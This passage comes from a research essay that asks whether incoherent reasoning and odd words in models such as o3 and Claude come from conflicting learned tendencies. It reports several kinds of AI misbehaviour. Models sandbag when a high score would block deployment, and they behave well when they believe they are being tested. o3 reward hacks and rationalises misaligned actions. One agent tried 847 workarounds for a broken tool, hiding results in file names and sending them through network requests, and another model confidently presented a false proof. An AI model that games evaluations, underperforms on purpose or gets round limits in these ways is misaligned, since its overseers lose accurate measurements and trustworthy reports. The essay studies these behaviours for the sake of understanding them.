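The three tests suggest that safety training did not remove the tendency. It barely changed in the first test and more than doubled in the second, where misaligned actions also rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The log test is the strongest evidence for removal, because misaligned actions fell there from 95.2% to 0.7%, but OpenAI cautions that o3 may have learned not to put this reasoning into words.

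The reasoning in the sandbagging test also depended on the situation. The researchers ran one version in which a high score would block the model's deployment and another in which a low score would. During capability training, reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to underperform. A shard tied to that kind of situation would produce this pattern, but so would a single goal of being deployed, since a model with that goal has more to work out when a good score would prevent deployment.

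A commenter on the toy environment suggests that capability training creates a drive towards reward, which safety training undoes or at least masks. The research team agrees in a reply, and says the biggest open question is how much safety training undoes the drive and how much it only masks it. The team adds that the drive is "definitely not completely undone".

Another participant thinks safety training mostly worked for the right reasons. OpenAI probably did not train o3 on tests like this one, so o3 is unlikely to have simply learned to behave well in them. The team replies that the released o3 still reward hacks, meaning that it earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. When o3 ignores the hint, it also reasons at length about whether it is in an alignment test.

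This would be masking if the model's belief that it is being tested causes its good behaviour. The researcher who wrote the reply would bet that it does, but had not checked by resampling the reasoning, or rerunning it from intermediate points to see which steps change the outcome.

All of this evidence comes from what o3 writes and does. It would be more convincing if researchers could find the drive inside the network and adjust it directly, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels. Without that, it is hard to tell whether safety training has masked the drive or only weakened it in some situations.

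### Evidence for a single set of preferences

Other research suggests that large models have one fairly consistent set of preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Coherent preferences must be transitive, so a model that prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences among three outcomes 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

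The researchers also gave each outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the model values it, with some random variation. If μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is its variance, the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x is ahead by one point and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

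Several separate tendencies, or shards, can together produce a single ranking of outcomes. Suppose one tendency assigns outcomes x, y and z utilities of 4, 1 and 0, and another assigns them 0, 2 and 1. The totals are 4, 3 and 1, so x ranks first, then y, then z, even though the second tendency gives y the highest utility. Any set of totals can be ranked this way, so a model that adds its tendencies' utilities together will have transitive preferences.

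The result would be different if the tendencies took turns. If a model had three tendencies that ranked the outcomes x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, and picked one at random for each question, its preferences would form a cycle a third of the time. The low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found is therefore evidence against tendencies that disagree about these outcomes and take turns at random. It does not help distinguish a single set of values from several tendencies that add up.

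The questions also all had the same form, a choice between two states of the world, so a tendency that becomes active only during a coding task or a test of honesty had little chance to appear. In the paper's own example of answers that depend on the question, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly. Even if the denial is a trained habit that hides a stable preference, the model would still have at least two dispositions on the subject.

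A related objection is that the preferences could shift with the wording. Mazeika and colleagues accept that framing can affect answers, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. This makes the measurement fairer, but it can hide instability. If a model chooses x 90% of the time when x is option A and 30% of the time when x is option B, the average of 60% looks like a mild preference for x, even though the model's favourite depends on the order.

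Larger models were more consistent across variations of the same comparison, so the objection is less serious for them. But swapping two options is a much smaller change than rewording the question, and rewording had a large effect in the toy environment.

Preferences can also follow a neat formula and still reverse. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounts future money hyperbolically, as people tend to. Under this rule, an amount A received after t months is worth

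A / (1 + kt)

today, where k measures impatience. With k set to 0.1 for illustration, $1,500 in six months is worth about $938, so $1,000 today is better. If both payments are two years further away, they are worth about $375 and $294, and the larger one is better. The preference has reversed because of the delay alone.

Larger models had increasingly similar utilities, even across model families, which is harder to reconcile with shard theory. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, these preferences depend less on each model's history of rewards than shard theory would suggest, although the rewards may also have been similar.

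### One character at a time

A model may instead play one character at a time. It learns from text by and about many kinds of people, so it can write in many voices, and later training makes one character, a helpful assistant, by far the most likely. A change in behaviour would then mean either that the model has switched to a different character or that the same character is responding to a new situation.

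On this account, traits should change together. This happens in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations too. A switch to a villainous character would explain why so many traits change at once. This is harder to explain if each trait is a separate shard.

o3 doesn't fit the simplest version of this account. At the end of capability training, it took misaligned actions in most runs of the log test, but OpenAI found no sign of a misaligned persona in its reasoning. Tests for emergent misalignment found no misaligned behaviour either. That looks more like a tendency confined to certain situations than a change of character.

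A defender of the one-character account could reply that o3 was playing an eager exam candidate rather than a villain. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a member of the research team notes that the model often justified misaligned actions by reasoning that its developers wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. An exam candidate trying to guess what the examiners want might reason the same way.

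The toy environment doesn't distinguish shards from characters, because an exam candidate would also look for hints about marks. The familiar-name circuit doesn't either, because a single careful character would answer questions about celebrities and decline those about strangers, and the circuit could be how the network does this. The maze network has no characters to play because it never learned from human text, but that also means it can't show whether language models have characters.

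A model could also have one main character and a set of reflexes that earned reward in training but don't belong to any character. A reflex could then keep producing a wrong answer while the character objects to it. The model's learned tendencies would conflict even though it has only one character.

If characters are active only one at a time, a conflict between them would resemble the switching version of the three-token example, so it wouldn't explain a word like "marinade".

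## Whether incoherence appears where learned tendencies collide

Answer thrashing is the best candidate for a clash between learned tendencies, because Anthropic could examine both the training behind it and the activity inside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes excerpts from a training episode in which the model calculated the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24 square centimetres, but the model had received more reward for answering 48 because the answer key was wrong.

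### The triangle problem

The model had reduced the problem to −½S = −12, where S is the area, and then wrote that S was 48. It checked this by multiplying −12 by −2 and accepted the result, 24, but then gave 48 as its final answer. It wrote that it kept giving 48 by accident, gave 48 again, corrected this to 24, and added in capitals that it had just typed 48 again. At one point it wrote, "I think a demon has possessed me". The response ended with a correct line of algebra that gave 24, followed by a boxed answer of 48.

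Anthropic's researchers used an attribution graph, which shows how features inside a network contribute to a particular output, to trace the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement. They also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another network's activity in words. Its description of the activity at one token in the problem mentioned a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48.

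The feature was active before the model had written anything, which a bias towards repetition can't explain. Such a bias could also make the model keep repeating a wrong number, and it may have made the episode longer.

Pope and Turner's sunflower example suggests a standard of naming the tendencies and the rewards that plausibly produced them, and this case comes close to meeting it. The faulty reward probably produced the tendency to answer 48 to this problem. The other tendency is to do the algebra correctly, which would have earned reward on many other problems.

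The evidence from inside the network is less complete for the triangle problem than for familiar names. In the familiar names study, Anthropic's researchers strengthened and weakened features and watched the answers change. For the triangle problem, Anthropic reports tracing the "say 48" feature, but not switching it off to see whether the thrashing stopped. A sceptic could also describe the episode without mentioning shards, as a memorised answer interfering with a calculation. That description still fits the clash hypothesis, which needs only two separable influences, one of which can be a memorised answer.

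The GRPO formula shows how a faulty answer key could build such a habit, though Anthropic may have used a different algorithm. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 24, but the key lists 48. If 15 of 16 attempts answer 24 and one answers 48 by mistake, the mistaken attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. If the mistaken attempt contains correct algebra, training makes the model more likely to derive 24 and then answer 48.

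This removes one objection to calling answer thrashing a by-product of training, because the rejected answer, 48, earned more reward here. Training on this problem would therefore preserve the thrashing as long as the response ended with 48. The faulty reward could also have created one of the two conflicting tendencies, so the by-product and clash explanations are compatible in this case.

### Why the text stayed readable

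The model alternated between two numbers in agitated but otherwise ordinary English. This looks as if one tendency controlled the output at a time, but adding the two tendencies' logits could produce the same pattern when no third token scores high under both.

For illustration, suppose the algebra gives 24 a logit of 4 and 48 a logit of 0, while the memorised answer gives them 0 and 5. Both tendencies give each of 1,000 unrelated words a logit of −4. The probabilities at the point where the model states its answer depend on how it combines the logits:

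| How the logits combine | 24 | 48 | All unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 27% | 73% | 0.2% |
| Averaged | 20% | 32% | 48% |

If the model added the logits, it would usually write 48, sometimes 24, and almost never nonsense, whereas averaging them would often produce nonsense. The excerpts contain no nonsense, which is weak evidence against averaging in this case. This also counts against explaining o3's vocabulary by a clash of learned tendencies, because the clearest known clash in a language model did not produce odd words.

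However, Claude and o3 were trained differently, and Claude's reasoning may be more readable for other reasons. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6, and an earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

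If the reward function favoured tidy reasoning, it could have suppressed odd vocabulary in Claude, though the size of this effect is hard to know. The remark about the demon suggests that the pressure for tidy reasoning was not very strong.

### Memorised names and numbers

Anthropic also observed answer thrashing in Claude Mythos Preview, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. It estimates that answer thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts. If that estimate refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be about 0.03%.

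In most cases, Mythos Preview recovered and completed its task or gave the correct response. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as a list with no items. Anthropic does not expect the behaviour to be at all common in real use, and saw no distressed thrashing of this kind in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic often found thrashing in Opus 4.6 on problems with faulty answer keys, but Mythos Preview also thrashed in other situations, including over variable names in code. In one example from *Answer Thrashing*, the model tried to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept writing "UseFieldNameByDefault" instead. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general, not just memorised answers, can cause the behaviour.

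Both names begin with "Use", so a memorised continuation could take over after the first few letters. Something similar could have happened in the 81.0 milliwatt case, since 81.0 has the same digits in the same order as 810, one of the two values the model had worked out. If so, the opposing influence could be just a habit of following one piece of text with another. Anthropic does not identify a reward that created either habit, so these examples support the clash hypothesis less strongly than the triangle problem does.

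One view in the LessWrong discussion *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* is that models seem incoherent because their usual persona conflicts with miscellaneous habits that were presumably useful in training but express no personality or goal. The opposing view is that this is empirically wrong and predicts the behaviour of successive models poorly. The "say 48" feature is a good example of such a narrow habit, but a few thrashing episodes are too little evidence to tell how much of a model's behaviour these habits explain.

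Collisions could also be much more common than thrashing. If 1% of the attempts in Opus 4.6's training involved a faulty answer key, and all the thrashing occurred in those attempts, then an overall rate of one transcript in 3,000 would mean that the model thrashed in only about 3% of them. In the rest, it would have given one answer or the other without a visible struggle. The 1% is invented, but any figure well above the rate of thrashing would mean that most collisions produce no thrashing.

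### Signs of distress

Anthropic also looked for features associated with emotion. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing in Opus 4.6, but also in many long chains of thought with no expressed distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, roughly 15 times the rate of thrashing implied by the later estimate. The feature is therefore a poor way to detect collisions, because even if every case of thrashing activated it, thrashing would account for less than a tenth of the episodes in which it was active.

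A more specific feature, for apologising about slips (usually of speech or typing), was active in many thrashing transcripts. This fits the complaints in the model's output about typing the wrong thing, and suggests that the network represented the wrong number as a slip rather than a change of mind.

Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's internal activity over 40 examples of thrashing. Activity associated with words such as "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. Activity associated with "safe", "content" and "calm" fell and rose again at the same points. Because the change coincides with the first error, it looks more like a response to the error than its cause.

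Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic also interviewed it about the behaviour. One instance described the behaviour as something outside the model's reasoning overriding its computation. This closely matches the clash hypothesis, but it is weak evidence because the interviewers had given some instances drafts of the system card, and a model's explanation of its own workings can be wrong even when it sounds plausible.

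### Long reversals without a clash

A model can change its answer many times without two tendencies clashing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probability problem where the model found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. It switched between them 30 times, with outbursts of "ARGH", and at one point put the odds at 50–50, or perhaps 55–45, before settling on one.

Unlike in the triangle problem, where the model had worked out the right answer and kept failing to write it, here it hadn't worked out which answer was right. If it had reconsidered 60 times, with an equal chance of choosing either answer each time, it would have switched answers about 30 times. A single aim of finding the intended answer and nearly balanced evidence are enough to explain the episode.

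Anthropic estimates the share of transcripts that contain at least ten reversals, in which the model commits to an answer and then changes it. That share never exceeded 4% during Opus 5's post-training, but it was above 10% early in the post-training of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Both figures are hundreds of times higher than the estimated rate of answer thrashing, so a count of reversals would mostly measure uncertainty rather than answer thrashing.

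Uncertainty is harder to distinguish from a clash between learned tendencies in an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The model was deciding which local network names its code should recognise. It repeatedly declared a choice final and then reopened the question, swore, and briefly added the name it had been leaving out. It ended with the same two names it had chosen at the start of the excerpt.

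One could describe this as a conflict between a tendency to check work and a tendency to finish, or as a single rule to keep checking until confident enough. Both tendencies would earn reward in other situations, since checking catches errors and an unfinished answer earns nothing. But the single rule would produce the same text, especially if the model's confidence kept rising and falling around the threshold, so we can't tell from the transcript which description is right.

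Sustained uncertainty and outbursts of frustration became less common by the end of Opus 4.8's post-training. Anthropic thinks the decline was genuine because it had not penalised the model for expressing either. The decline fits the prediction that practice removes conflicts between tendencies. But a model should also become less uncertain as it gets better at its tasks, so the decline doesn't favour the clash hypothesis.

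Some of the agitated text contains symbols that few people would put in their working notes. In a problem with an image, Opus 5 wrote a row of trophy emojis before a supposedly final formula, then angry faces and "NOOO!!!" after it. These symbols fit the meaning of the surrounding text, unlike the word "marinade" in a science puzzle.

Repeated failure can also lead to loops. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to prove an unprovable algebraic inequality, the model soon noticed that the problem was underspecified, but it tried anyway and got stuck. It then settled for a trivial case with the free variables set to zero, and went over this approach 56 times before confidently presenting an incorrect proof.

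In another task, a tool for running commands returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to work around the fault. Its methods included hiding results in file names and sending them through network requests. Activity associated with frustration peaked early, while activity associated with desperation built more slowly.

In both episodes, the model was attempting something it couldn't do, which is an obvious external cause. If they also counted as a conflict between a tendency to persist and a tendency to give up, so would almost any long failure, and the hypothesis would explain very little.

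### The missing seahorse emoji

In 2025, users found that several language models would confidently claim that there was a seahorse emoji, although Unicode, the standard that defines emojis, doesn't include one. When asked to show it, a model might produce a tropical fish, correct itself, try a horse, correct itself again, and continue for many lines. This looks a lot like answer thrashing, since the model repeatedly rejects what it has just written.

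Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) proposes a different cause. According to Vogel, the model correctly combines the ideas of a seahorse and an emoji inside the network, but the last step has to turn this combination into tokens that exist. Because there is no seahorse emoji, the model selects something similar. It then processes its own output, which doesn't match the combination it had formed.

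The last step compares the network's final vector, a list of numbers, with a vector for each token. As a simplified example, suppose the three numbers in each vector stand for "emoji", "sea" and "horse". The final vector is (1, 1, 1), a fish emoji has the vector (1, 1, 0), and a horse emoji has (1, 0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives each token's logit:

fish emoji: 1×1 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 2

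horse emoji: 1×1 + 1×0 + 1×1 = 2

A seahorse emoji would have scored 3. Without it, the fish and horse emojis are equally likely, so the model may alternate between them even though only one tendency is at work. Repeated self-correction is therefore not enough to show that two tendencies conflict.

In the seahorse case, the model lacks a way to write the right answer. That doesn't explain the triangle problem, where the model wrote the right answer, 24, several times in the excerpts, and the researchers found a feature that promoted the wrong number. It doesn't explain the variable names either, since ordinary letters can spell both of them. In answer thrashing, something favours the wrong answer.

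The seahorse example suggests another way odd words could appear without a clash between learned tendencies. If reinforcement learning led a model to form an idea that English has no good word for, the last step would have to choose a nearby word. That could make a word like "vantage" appear in unusual places. But it would not by itself explain the repetition, and nobody has shown that o3 has such ideas.

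### Tests that create conflicts on purpose

People noticed the thrashing episodes because the text was so unusual, which makes them a poor sample of all collisions between learned tendencies. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating conflicts themselves and recording every response.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examined conflicts between principles in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The researchers generated many requests that force a choice between two legitimate principles, gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each response favoured each principle. The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 of the requests.

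The measure compares different models, so a scenario scores high for disagreement if one model always favours honesty and another always favours kindness, even if both are consistent and write clearly. The study is good evidence that specifications leave conflicts unresolved and that different developers' models settle them differently. It does not measure whether a conflict makes an individual model's reasoning incoherent.

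Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview and other Claude models come closer to showing whether incoherence appears where learned tendencies collide, because Anthropic asked each model the same question many times. The models had to choose between a change in their own circumstances and being helpful or avoiding harm. Anthropic directly trains its models to be helpful and harmless, but it did not directly train Mythos Preview's preferences about its circumstances.

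The researchers asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and measured how often a model disagreed with its own majority answer. With two options, a model that chose at random would disagree almost half of the time. Every model tested disagreed less than 24% of the time, and Mythos Preview only 8%. The models mostly made the same choice even when there were values favoring each option.

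Changing the framing had a much larger effect. With a neutral question, Opus 4.6 preferred a change in its own circumstances to a slightly helpful outcome, such as saving a user several hours, 47% of the time. The rate rose to 80% when the prompt said the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and to 90% when it also said that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

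This pattern could come from several tendencies whose strength depends on the prompt, or from a single aim of giving the questioner a suitable answer. Either way, the conflict affected which option the models chose, and Anthropic reports no breakdown in the models' language. But the test asked for a preference between two options, which gave the models less opportunity to become incoherent than a long problem would.

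Anthropic's automated audits also measure "internal conflict", meaning visible tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 across about 2,400 transcripts, but Anthropic saw conflicted, distressed reasoning during both models' training. A model can therefore show little conflict in general and still switch back and forth over one memorised answer.

### Pushing on the network directly

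Researchers who create a conflict through a prompt cannot directly control how strongly each tendency is active inside the network. Anthropic researchers had more control in an experiment on Opus 4.6, where they weakened the model's internal representation of being in a test. Their method resembled the cheese edit in the maze network, except that they compared the model's activity on prompts that did and did not indicate a test.

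One of the vectors found in this way moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention testing less often. The largest increases were in cooperation with harmful requests. Random vectors had much smaller effects. Although the vector changed the model's behaviour, degenerate or otherwise unusual text stayed at negligible levels.

The researchers set the strength of the push at a tenth of the average size of the activity in the network's middle layer, because they found that this was roughly the most they could use without noticeably degrading the text. Stronger pushes could make it incoherent.

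This is a more plausible explanation of how a clash could produce nonsense than the simple addition of logits. If two tendencies pushed the network's activity far outside its usual range, the later layers might no longer turn it into sensible words. A defender of the clash hypothesis could argue that this happened in o3's sandbagging test.

But the researchers imposed these pushes from outside, so the network was never trained to handle them. When tendencies often occur together in training, the network could learn to handle the combination. The experiment also gives no reason to expect the same few words each time. To support the clash hypothesis, researchers would have to show that natural conflicts disturb a network as much as these artificial ones do.

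### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Much of the broader research on incoherence studies final answers and actions, not the wording of the reasoning. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues ask whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving like a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all. They run a model repeatedly on the same task and divide its errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. In its simplest form, the measure is

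incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means all of the error is consistent, and a score of 1 means all of it is inconsistent. The triangle problem shows how this works for numerical answers. The correct answer is 24, and the table gives three invented patterns of final answers.

| Final answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 48 | 576 | 0 | 0 |
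| 48 in half the runs, 24 in the other half | 144 | 144 | 0.5 |
| 48 in half the runs, 0 in the other half | 0 | 576 | 1 |

This measure can miss a real clash, because a model that thrashed in every run but always ended with 48 would count as perfectly coherent. It can also rate a model with no clash as completely incoherent, if the model guessed either 0 or 48 without thrashing.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more inconsistent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. This fits the clash hypothesis, because conflicting tendencies have more opportunities to become active in a longer chain of thought. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but larger models were more incoherent in several settings.

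Inconsistent answers could also arise without conflicting tendencies. Random sampling makes the runs differ slightly, and these differences can grow as the text gets longer. In the choice between 1/3 and 2/5, the final answer could depend largely on when the model stopped reconsidering. Repeating the problem would then give inconsistent answers, even though the model's task in every run was to find the intended one.

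## When and where strange text appears in OpenAI's o3

The rival explanations differ on which tasks should produce strange text and when in training it should appear. o3 has the fullest public record on both. For their September 2025 paper on scheming, Apollo Research and OpenAI counted the unusual words in o3's reasoning. Bronson Schoen of Apollo later read reasoning from copies of the model saved before its safety training.

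### Word counts

For the count, the researchers looked for words that are far more common in the chain of thought than in general web text, a method OpenAI used again in its 2026 post on metagaming. For each word, they compared two frequencies:

ratio = (word's share of the chain of thought) / (word's share of web text)

The web figures come from word frequencies that Tatman published in 2017. 1a3orn quotes results for "marinade" of 8,344 on science questions and 6,943 on alignment tests.

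These ratios are so large partly because "marinade" is rare on the web. If it made up one in every 10 million words of web text (a figure chosen for illustration), o3 would write it about once every 1,200 words on the science questions and once every 1,440 on the alignment tests. The ratio for "overshadow" reached about 60,000, but o3 didn't necessarily write it more often than "marinade", because "overshadow" may be rarer on the web.

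The comparison between the two settings is more reliable because the web figure cancels out. Dividing 8,344 by 6,943 gives 1.20, so "marinade" was about 20% more common on the science questions.

That counts against the idea that o3 writes strangely to hide its thoughts, since it would have most reason to do so in tests of its conduct. 1a3orn allows that a model could write strangely everywhere, so that strange writing never reveals when it has something to hide, much as a spy agency refuses to confirm or deny even harmless rumours. But the model would have to do this very consistently, and the tests of reasoning control described earlier suggest that models of o3's generation couldn't.

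The figures are also evidence against the clash hypothesis, though weaker evidence. Alignment tests are full of dilemmas, such as the sandbagging test, where o3 can answer well and lose an ability or answer badly and keep it. A chemistry question has no such dilemma and is probably closer to what o3 practised in training. If conflicts between learned tendencies produced most of the odd words, the alignment tests should have had many more of them than the chemistry questions.

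A word count may be a poor measure of incoherence, because ten chains of thought with one "marinade" each give the same count as one chain that repeats it ten times in a loop. The science questions, from the GPQA set, are also very hard, so o3 may have been stuck more often on them. The count shows that o3 doesn't need a moral dilemma to write "marinade", but dilemmas could still make loops longer or more frequent.

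Some of o3's other words depend on the subject. OpenAI found that in five of the scheming tests, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI", usually in reasoning about deception, evaluation or alignment. One reader of the post's chart reported that "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens, or about once every 2,900. "Marinade" appears regardless of the topic, but "Redwood" seems to have at least a loose meaning.

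Some readers suspected that the published passages were the strangest of a very large number. The word counts are good evidence against this because they also cover ordinary science questions. Schoen adds that the scheming paper almost always includes randomly selected examples alongside the hand-picked ones. One sceptic conceded that the odd words were very common but was still reluctant to draw conclusions from passages someone else chose.

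### Inside a single chain of thought

According to nostalgebraist, who has experimented with o3, a typical chain of thought on a GPQA question starts in an odd but readable style and soon fills up with "vantage", "parted" and "illusions". In one chemistry problem, o3 interrupts its work on the shape of a molecule to write "Let's marinade." R1's reasoning on the same problem is long and hesitant but in fluent English.

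According to nostalgebraist, o3 often leaves a loop with a remark that sounds embarrassed, and "Ok I'm going insane" appears word for word in other chains of thought besides the well-known one. Because the phrase recurs exactly, it seems more likely to be part of a learned routine than a reaction to one difficult moment. Reinforcement learning could have established this routine if loops that ended this way led to correct answers more often than loops that never ended.

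Two informal experiments tested how o3 responds to its own odd words. One user asked it to invent a sudoku and scattered some of these words, such as "disclaim" and "marinade", through the request. o3 ignored them. When the user replaced them with other random words, o3 commented in its reasoning on the nonsense, and the new words visibly affected the result. This suggests that training had taught o3 to treat its usual odd words as noise, which fits the idea that they are useless by-products.

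nostalgebraist instead asked o3 to think about a string of eight such words until it had worked out what they meant. o3 counted letters, tried synonyms and considered a cipher. It then wrote the same 14-word sequence 14 times, added "(lol)", and went on with the puzzle. It fell into several more loops of this kind without ever connecting them with the phrase it was studying. No dilemma was involved, although having the words in the prompt would have made them easier to repeat.

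Schoen doubts that such experiments show much about how the words function. OpenAI's models receive the user's message and their own reasoning in separately marked channels, so a model might use a word in one channel but fail to interpret it in the other. He thinks long identical repetitions are almost certainly useless, but he is certain that some uses of these words are not. He thinks it would obviously be a bad idea to delete "Myself" or "Redwood" from passages where the model seems to mean something by them. He describes a spectrum from "marinade" and "illusions" repeated 50 times to "watchers might check", with many cases in between that are hard to judge.

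nostalgebraist is less sure about "Myself". Schoen's impression is that o3 fairly consistently uses it for the character that writes the reasoning, and "ChatGPT" for the one that answers the user. nostalgebraist first had a similar idea but came to doubt it, because most uses seemed interchangeable with "I" or "we". One of the excerpts in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* supports both of them. It describes "Myself" as internal and links it to the reasoning channel, but a little later has "Myself as ChatGPT".

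### Before and after safety training

OpenAI trained o3 for capabilities, then for safety, and then released it. The version trained on anti-scheming rules came later, so that training can't explain the strange text in the released model.

The post on metagaming follows o3 through part of its capability training. Early on, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". As training continued, it used them more often, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario, such as a person checking the work or a program scoring it. In the alignment tests, the share of chains of thought that mentioned being in such a test also rose, from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI was not training the model on those tests.

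Schoen found the same pattern for "autop", which o3 uses in phrases such as "OpenAI autop grader". The word is almost absent at first and becomes much more common during capability training. He guesses that it comes from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for writing prompts automatically, and that o3 uses it loosely for anything to do with the software that runs and scores a test.

A steady rise during capability training is expected if the words are useful, if training reinforced them by accident, or if their meanings drifted. The clash hypothesis does not predict it, because practice should remove conflicts on familiar tasks. Random drift would not explain why the words settled on the same subject, but a model that earns reward by anticipating its grader has some use for words about graders. It is less clear why it would need several, unless "watchers" and "scoreboard" refer to different parts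 of the process.

The loops seem to have a different history. Schoen at first thought that capability training had caused all the deterioration in o3's reasoning. After he gained access to the earlier checkpoints, he reported with surprise that repetitions like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer in them, and that the worst examples in the released o3 seemed to result directly from safety training.

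o3 already used the odd words before safety training. In the post's excerpts from the late capability checkpoint, the model writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation" and adds "makes illusions" in brackets after a remark about reward. Safety training therefore seems to have made o3 much more likely to repeat these words.

The strength of this evidence depends mostly on Schoen's judgement. Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, repeats a colleague's claim that he has probably read more raw chain of thought than anyone else. What he read also changed his mind, so he is less likely to have seen only what he expected.

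But OpenAI has released only a few chains of thought from the earlier checkpoints, and Schoen admits that this makes the case hard to prove to outsiders. He and OpenAI have published a count of "watchers" at each checkpoint, but not a count of loops. Loops would be easy to count, since a computer can detect a word repeated ten times.

The comparison also can't show which part of the later training was responsible. Schoen blames supervised fine-tuning on sample reasoning texts. But deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o3's safety training, follows that stage with more reinforcement learning, and one of the compared models was saved before both stages and the other after both.

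### Why safety training might cause loops

If Schoen is right, the timing fits the clash hypothesis, which predicts a jump in strange text when a later training stage adds a tendency that conflicts with an old one. On this account, capability training gave o3 one way of reasoning, with its own vocabulary and a strong focus on graders, and fine-tuning then taught it to reason about written rules of conduct. The text would break down when both habits affect it at once.

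The location of the loops fits the hypothesis less well. A conflict between seeking reward and following rules should appear mainly where the two diverge, but nostalgebraist found that o3's reasoning also broke down on chemistry questions. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that the conflict is between writing styles rather than aims. If capability training taught o3 to write in clipped private jargon and fine-tuning taught it to write full sentences about policy, the two habits could interfere on any subject. This version is plausible, but a conflict between writing styles would not suggest a problem with the model's values.

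Conflicts also arose before safety training, but they seem to have had a different effect. Schoen describes a test with about 100 variants. In nearly all of them, the user explicitly permits something that would otherwise be alarming, such as deleting a folder of code. At the late capability checkpoint, the model did as it was told and hardly mentioned graders or oversight. The exception was a request for a convincing phishing email, supposedly for a training course. The model could recognize that obeying this request might be wrong, and it reasoned at length about the test's real purpose.

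In other tests, the model often responded to such conflicts with elaborate excuses, arguing that its developers secretly wanted the bad action. It did not loop in these cases, which suggests that conflict alone is not enough to make o3 repeat itself.

Loops could also be ordinary damage from imitating unfamiliar text. In supervised fine-tuning, each token of the sample text pushes up its own logit by an amount proportional to

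1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If the model would have written the token anyway, with a probability of 0.9, the push is 0.1. If the probability was 0.01, the push is 0.99, almost ten times as strong. Sample texts in plain policy English could have been full of improbable tokens for a model that had come to write like o3. Training on them would change the network a good deal, and some of the changes could weaken whatever had kept its repetitions in check.

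On this account, a loop can occur without two conflicting tendencies being active, because fine-tuning has made the network worse at writing. Loops should then appear wherever the reasoning is long and difficult, including in chemistry. The account's weakness is that it would explain almost any deterioration after almost any fine-tuning.

The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning amplified an existing useless habit. In deliberative alignment, a model with the safety rules in its prompt writes the sample texts. Developers then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning. If the model that wrote the samples was related to o3, the samples would have contained its odd words.

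Selection could make this worse. Suppose "disclaim" appears in 10% of the candidate texts but in 20% of those a grader keeps, because it is a natural word for declining a request. Training the model to imitate the kept texts would push its rate towards 20%. Once the word is common enough to occur several times close together, the bias towards repetition can turn it into a loop. This explanation fits "disclaim" very well but "marinade" hardly at all, since a safety policy has little reason to include that word.

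All three accounts predict that loops become more common after safety training, so the timing doesn't favour the clash hypothesis over the others. It does weaken explanations in which reinforcement learning on tasks produces the loops by itself, including the idea that o3 learned during capability training to use them to escape a stale line of thought. OpenAI has not published the sample texts, but knowing their origin would help to distinguish the damage account from the amplification account. If they were written in ordinary English, they could not have taught o3 to repeat "disclaim", and if models related to o3 wrote them, they were not very unfamiliar to it.

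### Whether drift is the default

Schoen, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn have debated what o3 shows about other models. All three regard the repetitions as useless, but they disagree about the changed words.

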